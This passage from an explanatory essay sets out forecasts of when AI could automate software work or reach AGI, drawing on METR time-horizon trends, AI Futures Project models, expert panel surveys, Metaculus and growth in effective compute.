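Even on the slowest of these trends, AI's time horizon reaches a working year before 2030. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should reconsider any plans based on long timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. However, the horizon for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time would take roughly ten months longer to reach a working year, assuming it doubles every 4.2 months. Most jobs also involve things that METR's tasks mostly leave out, such as unclear goals and other people.

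The AI Futures Project turns such trends into dates for automated AI research. In the forecast behind its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), it followed these steps:

1. Choose the horizon at which an AI could replace a company's best programmers.
2. Extend METR's trend to that horizon, either at a constant rate or with each doubling taking less time than the last.
3. Add time for the difference between test tasks and real work.
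4. Allow for AI speeding up the research on the way.

Forecasts change a lot if doubling times shrink. At a constant 4.2 months per doubling, the seven doublings from 16 hours to a working year take 29 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, those seven take 22 months, and infinitely many would take only 42 months. The argument for shrinking doubling times is that a person who can manage a year-long project needs few new skills for a two-year one, so later doublings should be easier. An AI that could do everything people can do would, in a sense, have an infinite horizon. But forecasters can't yet tell from the data how quickly doubling times shrink, so they choose that number largely by judgement.

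In December 2025 the project published a new model that moved its forecast for the automation of coding about three years later, mainly because the project now expected less help from AI before that point. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague then estimated a current doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These changes show that a precise measurement doesn't make a forecast stable when most of the uncertainty comes from later steps.

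### Panels with later dates

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported much later dates. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they would, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

AGI here means a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could write all of a company's software and still fail this test because of one job, such as teaching or negotiation, so the panel's forecast doesn't necessarily contradict a forecast of automated coding in 2028. The panel's dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, which the panel gives a median probability of 80%. Combining that probability with the median date gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050,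 so the date by which AGI is more likely than not must be later.

The definition doesn't explain the whole difference. If AI researchers soon had millions of AI programmers, they would probably make faster progress in automating the remaining occupations. An expert who expects AGI in 2050 must think this wouldn't happen soon or wouldn't help much. In another report the same year, the institute said recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. That is a reason to move the dates earlier, though perhaps not by much, because benchmarks measure the skills that are easiest to test.

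Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus fell between the two. In July 2026 its forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032, using definitions less demanding than the institute's.

### Computing power as a hidden input

Forecasters who use METR's time horizons still need to think about computing power, even though a chart of the horizons doesn't show chips, dollars or FLOP. The models improved partly because developers used more computing power.

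Effective compute brings computing power back into the forecasts. METR (2025) defines the gain from an older model to a newer one as the factor by which developers would have had to increase the older model's compute to match the newer one with the older algorithms, allowing about three months to adapt. If the newer model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, the gain is fourfold. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model projects time horizons from growth in effective compute rather than from the passage of time alone, so a forecaster can see what happens if spending slows.

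Training compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved about threefold a year, so effective compute grew nearly elevenfold a year. A horizon that doubles every 4.2 months grows about 7.2-fold a year. If the relation between these two growth rates holds, the horizon is roughly proportional to effective compute raised to the power 0.83.

If spending stopped growing, training compute would rise only 1.5-fold a year, as fast as computation gets cheaper. If algorithms still improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year and the horizon would double about every 6.6 months. Going from 16 hours to a working year would then take 46 months instead of 29. Algorithms might also improve more slowly, or faster if AI did more of the research. Extending the recent trend in horizons therefore assumes that budgets keep growing or that algorithms improve fast enough to offset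 slower spending growth.
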